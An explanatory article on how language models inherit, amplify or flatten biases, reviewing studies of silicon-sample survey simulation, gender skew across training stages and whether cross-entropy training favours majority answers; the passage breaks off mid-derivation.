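# Bias amplification and the loss of human variety in large language models

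## How a language model is trained and asked to answer for a group

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developers train it by fitting it to an enormous collection of human writing. Some groups produce far more of this writing than others, and writers mention some occupations mostly alongside men or mostly alongside women. A model's outputs can be as skewed as the text, which is called bias inheritance, or more skewed, which is called bias amplification. Flattening is a separate problem. When someone uses a model to answer questions on behalf of a group, such as women over 60, its answers may vary less than those the group's members would give.

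All of these terms describe how often a model gives each answer, so what they describe can't be observed in a single answer. Knowing where the frequencies come from helps in understanding the terms.

### Answers as random draws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris", while after "My favourite colour is", it spreads the probability over several colours. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each answer is therefore one draw from many possible answers, and the same question can get a different answer the next time.

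Suppose a survey question offers four options, and 55 per cent of a group choose A, 20 per cent B, 15 per cent C and 10 per cent D. Option A, the most common answer, is the mode. A model that represented the group perfectly on this question would give A a probability of 0.55 and D a probability of 0.10, so a thousand answers sampled from it would include roughly 550 As and 100 Ds.

A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the software picks a token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and near zero the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Even the perfect model would therefore return too many As at a low temperature, although the model itself had not changed.

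### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position, the training software checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise that probability slightly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Averaging this sum and reversing its sign gives the cross-entropy loss. The loss for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01, so the loss is much higher when the model treats something that happens as nearly impossible.

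The pretraining loss does not measure truth or good manners. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of pretraining as an accurate model of the distribution of the data, and online data contain plenty of prejudice and false information. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

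Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. They use the same loss as before, so the model learns to reproduce each demonstrated response token by token. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage shapes how a model responds more than it adds new abilities. By Lambert's account, the datasets have grown from about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for the open Tülu 3 recipe in 2024, most of which were written by other models.

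Preference training rewards a language model for producing whole responses that a judge would choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers set the strength of this penalty with a number called beta.

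Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a test. The model attempts a problem many times and receives a reward when, for instance, its proof is verified or its code passes the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this training can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. It also notes that developers who train models for reasoning and agent tasks often skip preference training entirely.

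*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model. The institute pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then made a reasoning model from it by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in that order. For the larger version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Few commercial recipes are this simple. Lambert reports that many developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then train a single model to imitate them all, and that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing.

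The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Preference training and reinforcement learning, which follow pretraining, have different objectives, so a model can do well on either while its answers drift away from those frequencies. A base model and the assistant built on it may therefore give quite different spreads of answers to the same survey question.

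### Persona prompts and simulated respondents

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form: the researcher lists traits such as age, gender and education, presents a question or an experimental situation, and has the model predict how this type of person would respond. The result is a simulated respondent, and many researchers call a collection of them a silicon sample. A "digital twin" is a more detailed variant whose prompt also includes a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts.

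The wording of the prompt depends on the kind of model. A base model needs an unfinished text to complete, so Lyman and colleagues gave their base models a few first-person sentences about the respondent and the beginning of an answer. Assistants tend to reply to such a text instead of completing it, so the researchers changed "I am" to "You are" and added an instruction to continue as though the model were the respondent.

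Researchers also differ in how many answers they request at once. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints since the start of 2023 that made substantive use of silicon samples. Sixty-six collected answers a few at a time, typically resetting the model in between, and 17 collected many answers from a single prompt (eight did both).

### The original proposal

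Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a silicon sample in *Out of One, Many*, which *Political Analysis* published in February 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Lyman and colleagues describe the version they used as an early base model with little post-training. The results are best read as a historical record of what one base model could do on American politics, because today's assistants have had much more training of a different kind.

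Most researchers at the time treated bias as a single property of a model. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, one for each sort of person whose writing it has absorbed, and that a suitable prompt can select among them. They gave the name "algorithmic fidelity" to the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. A model with high fidelity should meet four criteria:

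- People cannot tell its responses from human ones.
- A reader can infer the persona's traits from the response.
- The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- The responses show the same links between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do.

The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of them and asks instead for repeated support across measures, data sources and groups.

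People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the public, so the proposed remedy was to take the mix of people from a real survey. If V is a vote and B a set of background traits, the overall vote is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with each background, and the model supplies only P(V | B), the vote given the background. This corrects for, say, too many young men in the training text, but not for a wrong P(V | B), and its proponents accept that the method depends on the model getting this part right.

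The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each real respondent by filling in a template with that person's survey answers. The categories could be coarse. In one study, "middle-aged" meant 25 to 39 and "old" meant 40 to 60. For the studies that needed generated text, they set the temperature to 0.7, which they acknowledged favours predictable answers at the expense of diversity.

Their first study had GPT-3 list four words that describe Republicans and four that describe Democrats, once for each of 2,107 backstories. The team then hired 2,873 people to judge these lists alongside lists written by the real respondents. The judges attributed 61.7 per cent of the human lists to a person, and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with the 33 per cent expected from chance.

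A second study compared the presidential votes GPT-3 generated for simulated respondents with the votes their human counterparts reported in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The figures below are percentages, and the last two columns give the share of simulated respondents whose vote matched their human counterpart's.

| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, independents |
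|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 85 | 59 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 87 | 62 |
| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 89 | 53 |

The 2020 row is the hardest test because that election took place after GPT-3's training data ended. Much of the agreement probably comes from the backstories, since they included the respondent's party and ideology. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but little better than chance for independents, whose backstories reveal the least about how they voted. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

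In the third study, which went beyond voting, the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On average, the simulated values differed from the human ones by only 0.026. The researchers' claim was about distributions, and they did not expect each simulated respondent to match its human counterpart, because each answer is a random draw.

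### Three ways to get a group wrong

The four-option question from earlier helps distinguish the several ways a claim about distributions can fail. The simulated percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own answers | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong commonest answer | 20 | 55 | 15 | 10 |
| Right commonest answer, given too often | 85 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
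| Right spread, wrong people | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

A model that swaps A and B gets wrong what most of the group chooses, but a measure of variety alone would not detect the error because the model's answers are exactly as varied as the group's.

When a model answers A 85 per cent of the time, its answers still show that most people choose A, but the share choosing D falls from one in ten to one in fifty. This loss of variation is called flattening, and Lam and colleagues still found too little variation in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

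In the last row, the simulated totals match the real ones exactly, so the error appears only when the group is broken down into subgroups. If nine of the ten people who choose D are tenants, but nine of the ten simulated respondents who choose it are homeowners, anyone using the simulation to find out who holds that view would wrongly conclude that most of them are homeowners.

In their voting study, Argyle and colleagues converted each of GPT-3's probabilities into a definite vote, with 0.5 as the dividing line, before calculating agreement. A backstory with a 51 per cent chance of a Republican vote and one with a 99 per cent chance both counted as Republican votes. The agreement figures are therefore good for detecting votes assigned to the wrong people, but they can hardly show whether a model is too sure of the majority choice among people with the same background.

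### Who uses simulated people

Simulated people are appealing because they save the effort and cost of recruiting real ones. The GPT-3 part of the word-list study cost $29. Lam and colleagues put the cost of 60,360 simulated respondents at about $300 to $600, depending on the method. Social scientists use simulated people to try out questions and experiments before running them with real participants. Hullman and colleagues report that some scholars also hope to use them to study elites, small minorities and other groups that are hard to reach. Researchers have the fewest real answers from these groups to check a simulation against, so a missing view could easily go unnoticed.

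Pollsters have a commercial interest too, since the data they sell includes opinions that few people hold. The polling company Verasight built a synthetic sample from the characteristics of 1,500 people in its June 2025 survey. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that the models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 per cent of the real respondents did.

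When simulated people interact, a missing minority can change the outcome for the whole group. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that some collective patterns arise only when the members of a population differ enough. They point to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, in which each person joins a crowd once enough others have joined. If option D in the survey question were "I would protest even if nobody else did", ten such people in a hundred might be enough to bring out the more hesitant, but two might not.

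## What counts as amplifying a bias rather than repeating it

The remedy depends on whether a model inherited a skew or amplified it. Better-balanced data can correct an inherited skew but may do little about one that arises during training. A model that amplifies a skew also passes the larger skew on to any later model that learns from its outputs.

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher measures the same skew in the training data and in the outputs, then subtracts. With two groups, a simple measure of skew is the distance from an even split. Suppose men make up 70 per cent of the pilots in a training corpus, which is a skew of 20 percentage points. A model whose pilots are also 70 per cent men has inherited the bias. If 85 per cent of its pilots are men, the skew is 35 points and the model has amplified the bias by 15. With T as the percentage of women in the training data and G as the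 percentage in the generated text:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A negative result means the skew has shrunk. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the formula ignores which group is ahead. A model that made 85 per cent of its pilots women would also score 15, even though it had reversed the original bias.

### Early measurements on photographs

The comparison goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied programs that label photographs. One program labelled the activity in each picture and the person doing it. Women were 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84 per cent of the people cooking in the program's labels for new photographs. These programs did not write text, so the figures are mainly of historical interest and provide little evidence about current language models.

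Across 212 activities, the gender skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Across 66 kinds of object in a second collection, it grew by an average of 3.6 points. Growth was larger where the training data were already lopsided. Among those at least 70 per cent tied to one gender, it averaged 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. The results varied a lot, though, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

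In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the object results and found that much of the effect came from a simple miscalibration. The program labelled 75.6 per cent of the people as men, when 71.2 per cent were. Once the researchers moved the cut-off so that the program gave the right overall number of "man" labels, average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The program's general excess of "man" labels had looked like strengthened stereotypes about particular objects. A low temperature can similarly enlarge a skew in a language model's answers.

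Wang and Russakovsky's second criticism was that the 2017 measure mixes two kinds of error. Men were 70 per cent of the people pictured with keyboards and 83 per cent in the program's labels. Either the presence of a man made the program more likely to report a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard made it more likely to report a man. They separated the two by holding one label at its true value and checking the other. In photographs of men, the program reported keyboards too rarely. In photographs with keyboards, it reported men 78 per cent of the time, so the error was in the gender labels.

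An even split can also be the wrong reference point. Men were 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens, which is a bias toward men under the 2017 measure. But the collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so women were more likely than men to be pictured with ovens. When the program cut the men's share by 10 points, it strengthened the link between women and ovens, yet bias fell under the 2017 measure. The same error could occur with any text corpus that mentions men more often than women. Later work, such as *DPA* (2024), replaces the counts with a test of predictability. Under this test, bias has grown if a second program can guess the activity from a person's gender more easily using the first program's labels than using the true ones.

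### Which baseline to use

The formula takes the training data as its baseline, but many studies of bias compare a model with something else, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a model might write stories in which 20 per cent of engineers are women, when women are 30 per cent of the engineers in its training corpus, 15 per cent of working engineers, and 10 per cent of the engineers in human-written versions of the same stories. Compared with the corpus, the model amplifies a bias toward men by 10 points, but it overrepresents women by 5 points compared with the workforce and by 10 points compared with the human writers.

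Researchers can tell what training added to a bias only by comparing the model's output with its training corpus. This baseline is the hardest to obtain because most commercial developers keep their training data private. Even with an open corpus, researchers have to infer people's gender from nearby words.

Comparing a model's output with public labour statistics shows whether a reader would come away with a false picture of the workforce, but not where the error came from. A model that understates the number of women in a job may only be repeating a bias in its corpus.

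Survey answers are the natural baseline for simulated respondents, but they can't show where an error came from. For example, Argyle and colleagues had no count of voting preferences in GPT-3's training text, so the errors in its simulated votes are not evidence for or against amplification.

### The bias amplification paradox

Even a comparison with the training corpus can mislead. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations from short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in images from the program's public training data whose captions named the same occupation. The gender skew seemed to grow by 12.57 percentage points on average,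 which is odd because the program is trained to fit its data.

The researchers traced most of the gap to the way people write captions. Writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 per cent of the images of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30 per cent of those of male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so they resembled only the captions that left it out. Among training images of engineers, women made up 40 per cent of those whose captions mentioned gender, 10 per cent of those whose captions did not, and 25 per cent overall. Women made up 10 per cent of the engineers Stable Diffusion generated, which matches the training images with captions like the prompt but looks like amplification when compared with the overall 25 per cent.

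Gender words did not explain all of the mismatch. Captions containing "president" covered the heads of companies and sports associations, while the prompts mostly produced images of national leaders. Seshadri and her co-authors therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer and closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
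| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as the prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates the amplification because more than half of the captions stated a gender, and the model followed that instruction 98 per cent of the time. The 2.05 figure is a fairer estimate of the amplification that remains when the caption doesn't state a gender. Some prompt wordings also still produced amplification after the matching. With "A portrait photo of" followed by an occupation, it was still 8.72 points after both corrections.

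The objection explains most of the measured amplification, but the pictures are still just as unbalanced. Hardly anyone uses a training caption as a prompt. Someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman one time in ten, although women appear in a quarter of the training images of engineers. The dispute is over what exaggerated the association, and the evidence points mostly to the habits of caption writers rather than to training.

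The objection probably applies to text too, because people also write "female engineer" and "male nurse" when they think the reader will assume otherwise. A count that includes those phrases overstates how often women appear after the plain word "engineer". The size of the error could be quite different in text than in captions, since a caption is a few words long and an article may mention someone's gender many times. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a known amount of biased text to the training data. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) reports that, in such experiments, models amplified some biases disproportionately, including those about sexual orientation.

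### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo-7B

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) could compare a language model with its corpus because the Allen Institute for AI had released both. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from the corpus, Dolma, and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For most occupations, the female share of gendered words was also lower than women's share of workers in US labour statistics.

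The researchers then generated more than three million texts with OLMo-7B. Most openings were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the" followed by an occupation, but some were flattering or unflattering. They tested the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and an "Instruct" version also trained on preferences with DPO. For some of the sectors, the table shows the percentage-point change in women's share from Dolma to each model's outputs.

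| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Management | −5.8 | +17.8 | +44.0 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

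The base model amplified the bias in the expected direction. Averaged over all occupations, the distance from an even gender split rose from 25 points in Dolma to 35 in the model's outputs. But women's share also fell in some sectors where Dolma skewed toward them. In personal care, the skew toward women shrank from eight points to two. The base model shifted toward men almost everywhere, so it did not strengthen every stereotype.

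The caption problem applies to this comparison, since Dolma's counts include phrases like "female pilot" and the prompts do not. The counting rules also differed. In the corpus, a sentence such as "the nurse handed him the form" added a male word to the tally for nurses. In the outputs, the researchers discarded any text that mentioned both genders, which tends to make the remaining texts look more one-sided. Differences like these could plausibly produce gaps of five or ten points. Sampling settings are a less likely cause, because changing the temperature or other sampling rules made very little difference.

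The reversal after post-training is much harder to explain away, because if phrases like "female pilot" inflate women's share in Dolma, removing them would make the rise in the Instruct model look even larger. In architecture and engineering, women's share is about 19 per cent in Dolma and 70 per cent in the Instruct model. The formula with vertical bars gives −11 for that change, which would mean only that the model had become more balanced. Over all occupations, the Instruct model's average distance from an even split is 25 points, the same as Dolma's, so the formula would show no change.

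The stereotypes persisted, with women gaining least in jobs such as repair and construction. The post-training data do not fully explain the rise either, since 61 per cent of the gendered words in the fine-tuning data were still male. In the preference data, both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned male, the rejected ones more so. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast pushed the model toward women, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

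### Following Olmo 3 through post-training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined the smaller version of Olmo 3 at four points in its training: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. At each point, they had the model write 2,400 short life stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the person's gender. Another language model then classified each main character as male, female or unstated. This classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time on a separate set of stories whose prompts had given the gender.

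Compared with the base model, the odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so the effect of a given ratio on the share of women depends on the starting share. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a share of 50 per cent to 76 per cent, and a share of 10 per cent to 26 per cent. Most of the change had happened by the end of fine-tuning. The later increases are less certain because the uncertainty ranges for the three ratios overlap widely.

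Differences between occupations remained very large. With the other factors held equal, the odds that a character was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Post-training put more women in the stories overall but kept the familiar ranking of jobs by how likely they were to be held by a woman.

The fine-tuning data contain 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, a difference far too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. The model therefore probably didn't just pick up the bias from its fine-tuning data, but this isn't certain, because the researchers judged the occupation mentions from the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to reproduce the replies.

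Some of the jump after fine-tuning may also reflect a change of prompt, because the base model received an unfinished text and the later versions received an instruction. Gadhia and colleagues chose some occupations because the base model already favoured women in them. This is probably a smaller problem, since the base model had a higher share of women than the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations they considered. They did not count genders in the pretraining corpus, so their results cannot show whether the base model inherited this lean or amplified it. They also say that labour statistics are a reference point and not a target for models to match.

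The share of stories about each gender and the variety within those stories need separate measures. In a further experiment, the prompt stated the person's gender, and the researchers measured how much the content of the stories varied for each gender. The base model's stories about women were somewhat more varied than its stories about men. Fine-tuning increased the variety of the stories about men by about one standard deviation, but that of the stories about women by only about a quarter of one. After the two later stages, the stories about men were still more varied than the base model's, while those about women were not measurably so. A model can therefore write about women more often and still write less varied stories about them than about men.

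### When a model contradicts its corpus

ClinicalBERT is an older kind of language model, trained on hospital notes, that fills in a missing word in a sentence. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from such notes and measured how the probabilities of words like "refused" and "agitated" changed. Of 32 statistically significant differences from white male patients, 21 (65.6 per cent) ran in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes. For instance, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

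Soetan calls these contradictions amplification and concludes that the model generated most of its bias itself. They are not amplification as defined here, because the skew changed direction instead of growing. The audit could not have detected amplification in the ordinary sense. If the notes used a word slightly more often for one group and the model made it far more likely for that group, the audit would have classed the result as reflecting the data.

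The evidence for the contradictions is also thin. The audit counts a difference in "agitated" as a contradiction although its rates were nearly equal, at 4.38 per 10,000 words for white patients and 4.62 for Black patients. The rates for Asian patients are all zero or multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that some rest on a single occurrence in about 2,100 words. The tables list only 17 of the 32 significant differences. As with the image captions, the prompts may not resemble the training text, because the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes, as Soetan acknowledges. Soetan also acknowledges that the word counts ignore context. The audit gives some reason to suspect that ClinicalBERT departs from its corpus, but the 65.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often it does.

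### Skews that appear in post-training

Post-training can also create a bias that the base model barely shows. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of ten open models choose which of two job applicants to call for an interview. They varied one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest age. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with drops in eight of the ten models. A comparison of saved versions of the Olmo models from different stages of training suggested that supervised fine-tuning was the source.

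The base version of IBM's Granite 4 called Black applicants 6.5 points less often than white ones and showed no difference by age. After post-training, it called Black applicants one point more often than white ones, but older applicants were at a 10-point disadvantage. An audit of race alone would have shown a clear improvement. Across the ten models, the average shifts for race and gender were small and came largely from a few outliers, so the age result is more general.

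Measured bias also depends on the kind of test. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that models trained to follow human values appear unbiased when tested openly for racial bias, yet the same training strengthens racial stereotypes in word-association tasks. Both of these studies use an earlier or less aligned version of the model as the baseline, so they show what post-training changed but not how either version compares with the pretraining corpus.

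## Whether predicting text by itself favours the majority answer

Several of the skews described so far arose in post-training. According to one explanation, flattening instead comes from pretraining, because any model that learns by predicting text will favour the most common answer. If this is right, better data and more careful post-training can do little to restore variety.

### The argument from the loss function

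Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, put forward this explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train language models on online text with likelihood losses such as cross-entropy.
2. These losses reward a model for producing the likelier output for any given piece of text.
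3. Training therefore discourages a wide range of acceptable answers to the same question.
4. When the model answers for a group, differences within the group disappear. A model answering as a woman, for example, loses the differences between Black women and white women.

Wang and her co-authors conclude that newer models will not easily escape the problem while developers keep training them to maximise the likelihood of online text. The claim does not cover other kinds of training, such as pretraining on human feedback or training on a new dataset that records who wrote each text. They also found that four models gave less varied answers than human participants, but all four had been through some post-training, so the comparison cannot show which stage of training caused the difference.

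The argument's first step is accurate, but its second is ambiguous. The phrase "rewarding the likelier output" could mean rewarding a model for choosing the most probable answer, which the rest of the argument requires, or for giving every answer the right probability.

### Why the commonest answer wins on accuracy

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) proposes the "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", that models give the most common opinion because training rewards correct guesses. Under this hypothesis, models would flatten opinions even if the training text represented everyone's perfectly. The title refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's "das Man", the anonymous "they" in phrases like "they say".

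Their proof concerns a model that has to guess the opinion of an unknown member of a group. If a share pᵢ of the group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is:

match rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Let p₁ be the largest share. Replacing every p in the sum with p₁ cannot make the total smaller, and the q's add up to 1, so the match rate cannot exceed p₁. The model reaches this maximum by giving opinion 1 every time.

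In the four-option example, with its 55/20/15/10 split, always answering A gives a match rate of 0.55. Answering in the true proportions gives 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.375. A model that matches the real distribution therefore scores lower than one that never gives B, C or D. Even with two opinions split 51 to 49, always giving the more common one scores highest, although the gain over answering in proportion is only about one percentage point.

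The proof is sound, but it applies to language models only if their training maximises the match rate. Li and colleagues write that models are generally trained "to maximize the accuracy or likelihood of their outputs", as though the two were interchangeable. Their survey experiment doesn't show whether predicting text by itself favours the majority answer, because it used only models with post-training.

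### What cross-entropy rewards

During pretraining, a model doesn't have to choose an answer at all. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, which is sometimes a minority opinion. If many members of the group write down their answers, the average loss is:

L(q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ)

The table compares the two measures for several invented models answering the four-option question.

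| Model's probabilities for A, B, C, D (%) | Match rate (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 20, 15, 10 | 0.375 | 1.17 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.250 | 1.39 |
| 85, 8, 5, 2 | 0.493 | 1.44 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.538 | 2.09 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.550 | infinite |

The last model scores best on match rate, and the first scores best on cross-entropy. On cross-entropy, the flattened model in the third row scores worse than even a model that treats all four options as equally likely. Moving one percentage point of the flattened model's probability from A to D would reduce its cross-entropy by 0.034 but slightly lower its match rate.

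The true proportions are always the best answer under cross-entropy. The extra loss from using probabilities q when the true ones are p is:

L(q) − L(p) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. Since log x is at most x − 1, the sum of pᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) is at most the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The extra loss is minus the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. An ideal pretrained model therefore keeps the 55/20/15/10 split, and the third step of the cross-entropy argument fails.

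The fourth step fails for the same reason. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in the group are tenants, and nine of the ten who choose D are tenants. Then 30 per cent of tenants choose D, compared with about 1 per cent of everyone else. A model that ignored the word "tenant" and still gave D a probability of 10 per cent would have a higher average loss on tenants' answers than one that used the word. Training to reduce cross-entropy therefore favours learning differences between subgroups whenever the text reveals them.

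However, the ideal model preserves only the variety in its training text. If tenants who favour D seldom write about it online, the model will understate support for D however well it fits the text. Li and colleagues call this the "biased sample hypothesis", and it is a case of bias inheritance.

### How close pretrained models come to the ideal

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why real pretraining should come fairly close. If a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such easy improvements. To test this, they sampled repeated answers at a temperature of 1 from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well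 calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. Calibration was unreliable in instruction-tuned models and in base models that wrote out their reasoning first. These questions had correct answers, though, and a model could be well calibrated on facts but still misestimate how opinions are distributed.

Base models match the distribution of human opinions better than their post-trained versions do, but still far from perfectly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. It measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one. The base models averaged 0.25 to 0.27, hardly better than the 0.27 scored by an even split between the options, while the post-trained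 models averaged 0.37 to 0.46. The base models beat the even split more clearly on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. They also reproduced the pattern of differences between demographic groups, but at only about 70 per cent of its real size.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated human behaviour, found that base models came closer to the human distribution on questions where human answers varied more, while instruction-tuned models were further off. If pretraining favoured the majority answer, base models should have done worst on these questions. The result is what one would expect if base models spread their answers too widely.

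Other results suggest that base models err toward too much variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' answers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the standard deviation was 1.22 times the human figure. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that text from base models becomes less predictable as it gets longer, while human writing stays about equally predictable throughout. Models are pretrained on human text, but when they generate, they have to continue from their own mistakes. On ordinary prose, the rise in unpredictability was only slightly smaller in larger models. Some of this excess variety is incoherent text, which gives developers a reason to narrow a model's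 outputs before release.

In Ziaei's comparison, the spread fell from 1.22 to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning with the Tülu 3 recipe. This drop does not necessarily support the original argument, even though this stage also uses cross-entropy, because the model was now trained on different texts, most of them written by other models. If those texts are much alike, a model that matches them perfectly will be narrow too. This explanation is plausible, but Ziaei did not test it.

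### Errors from too little data

No real model reaches the minimum of the loss, and rare answers are the hardest to learn. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that models gave too little probability to sentences from the language they were learning, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed sentences. So at least some of the probability missing from rare sentences had gone to ill-formed sentences rather than common ones.

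Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, work out when imperfect training reduces variety. They use the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn independently from the same distribution are identical. For the group in the four-option example, this is 0.375, the sum of squares calculated earlier. The collision ratio is a model's collision probability divided by the group's. A ratio of 1 means the model has as much variety as the group, a higher ratio indicates mode collapse, and a lower one indicates over-dispersion.

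Suppose developers could train the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Let bᵢ be the average probability these models give to option i, minus the true probability. The expected collision probability is then:

true collision probability + variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

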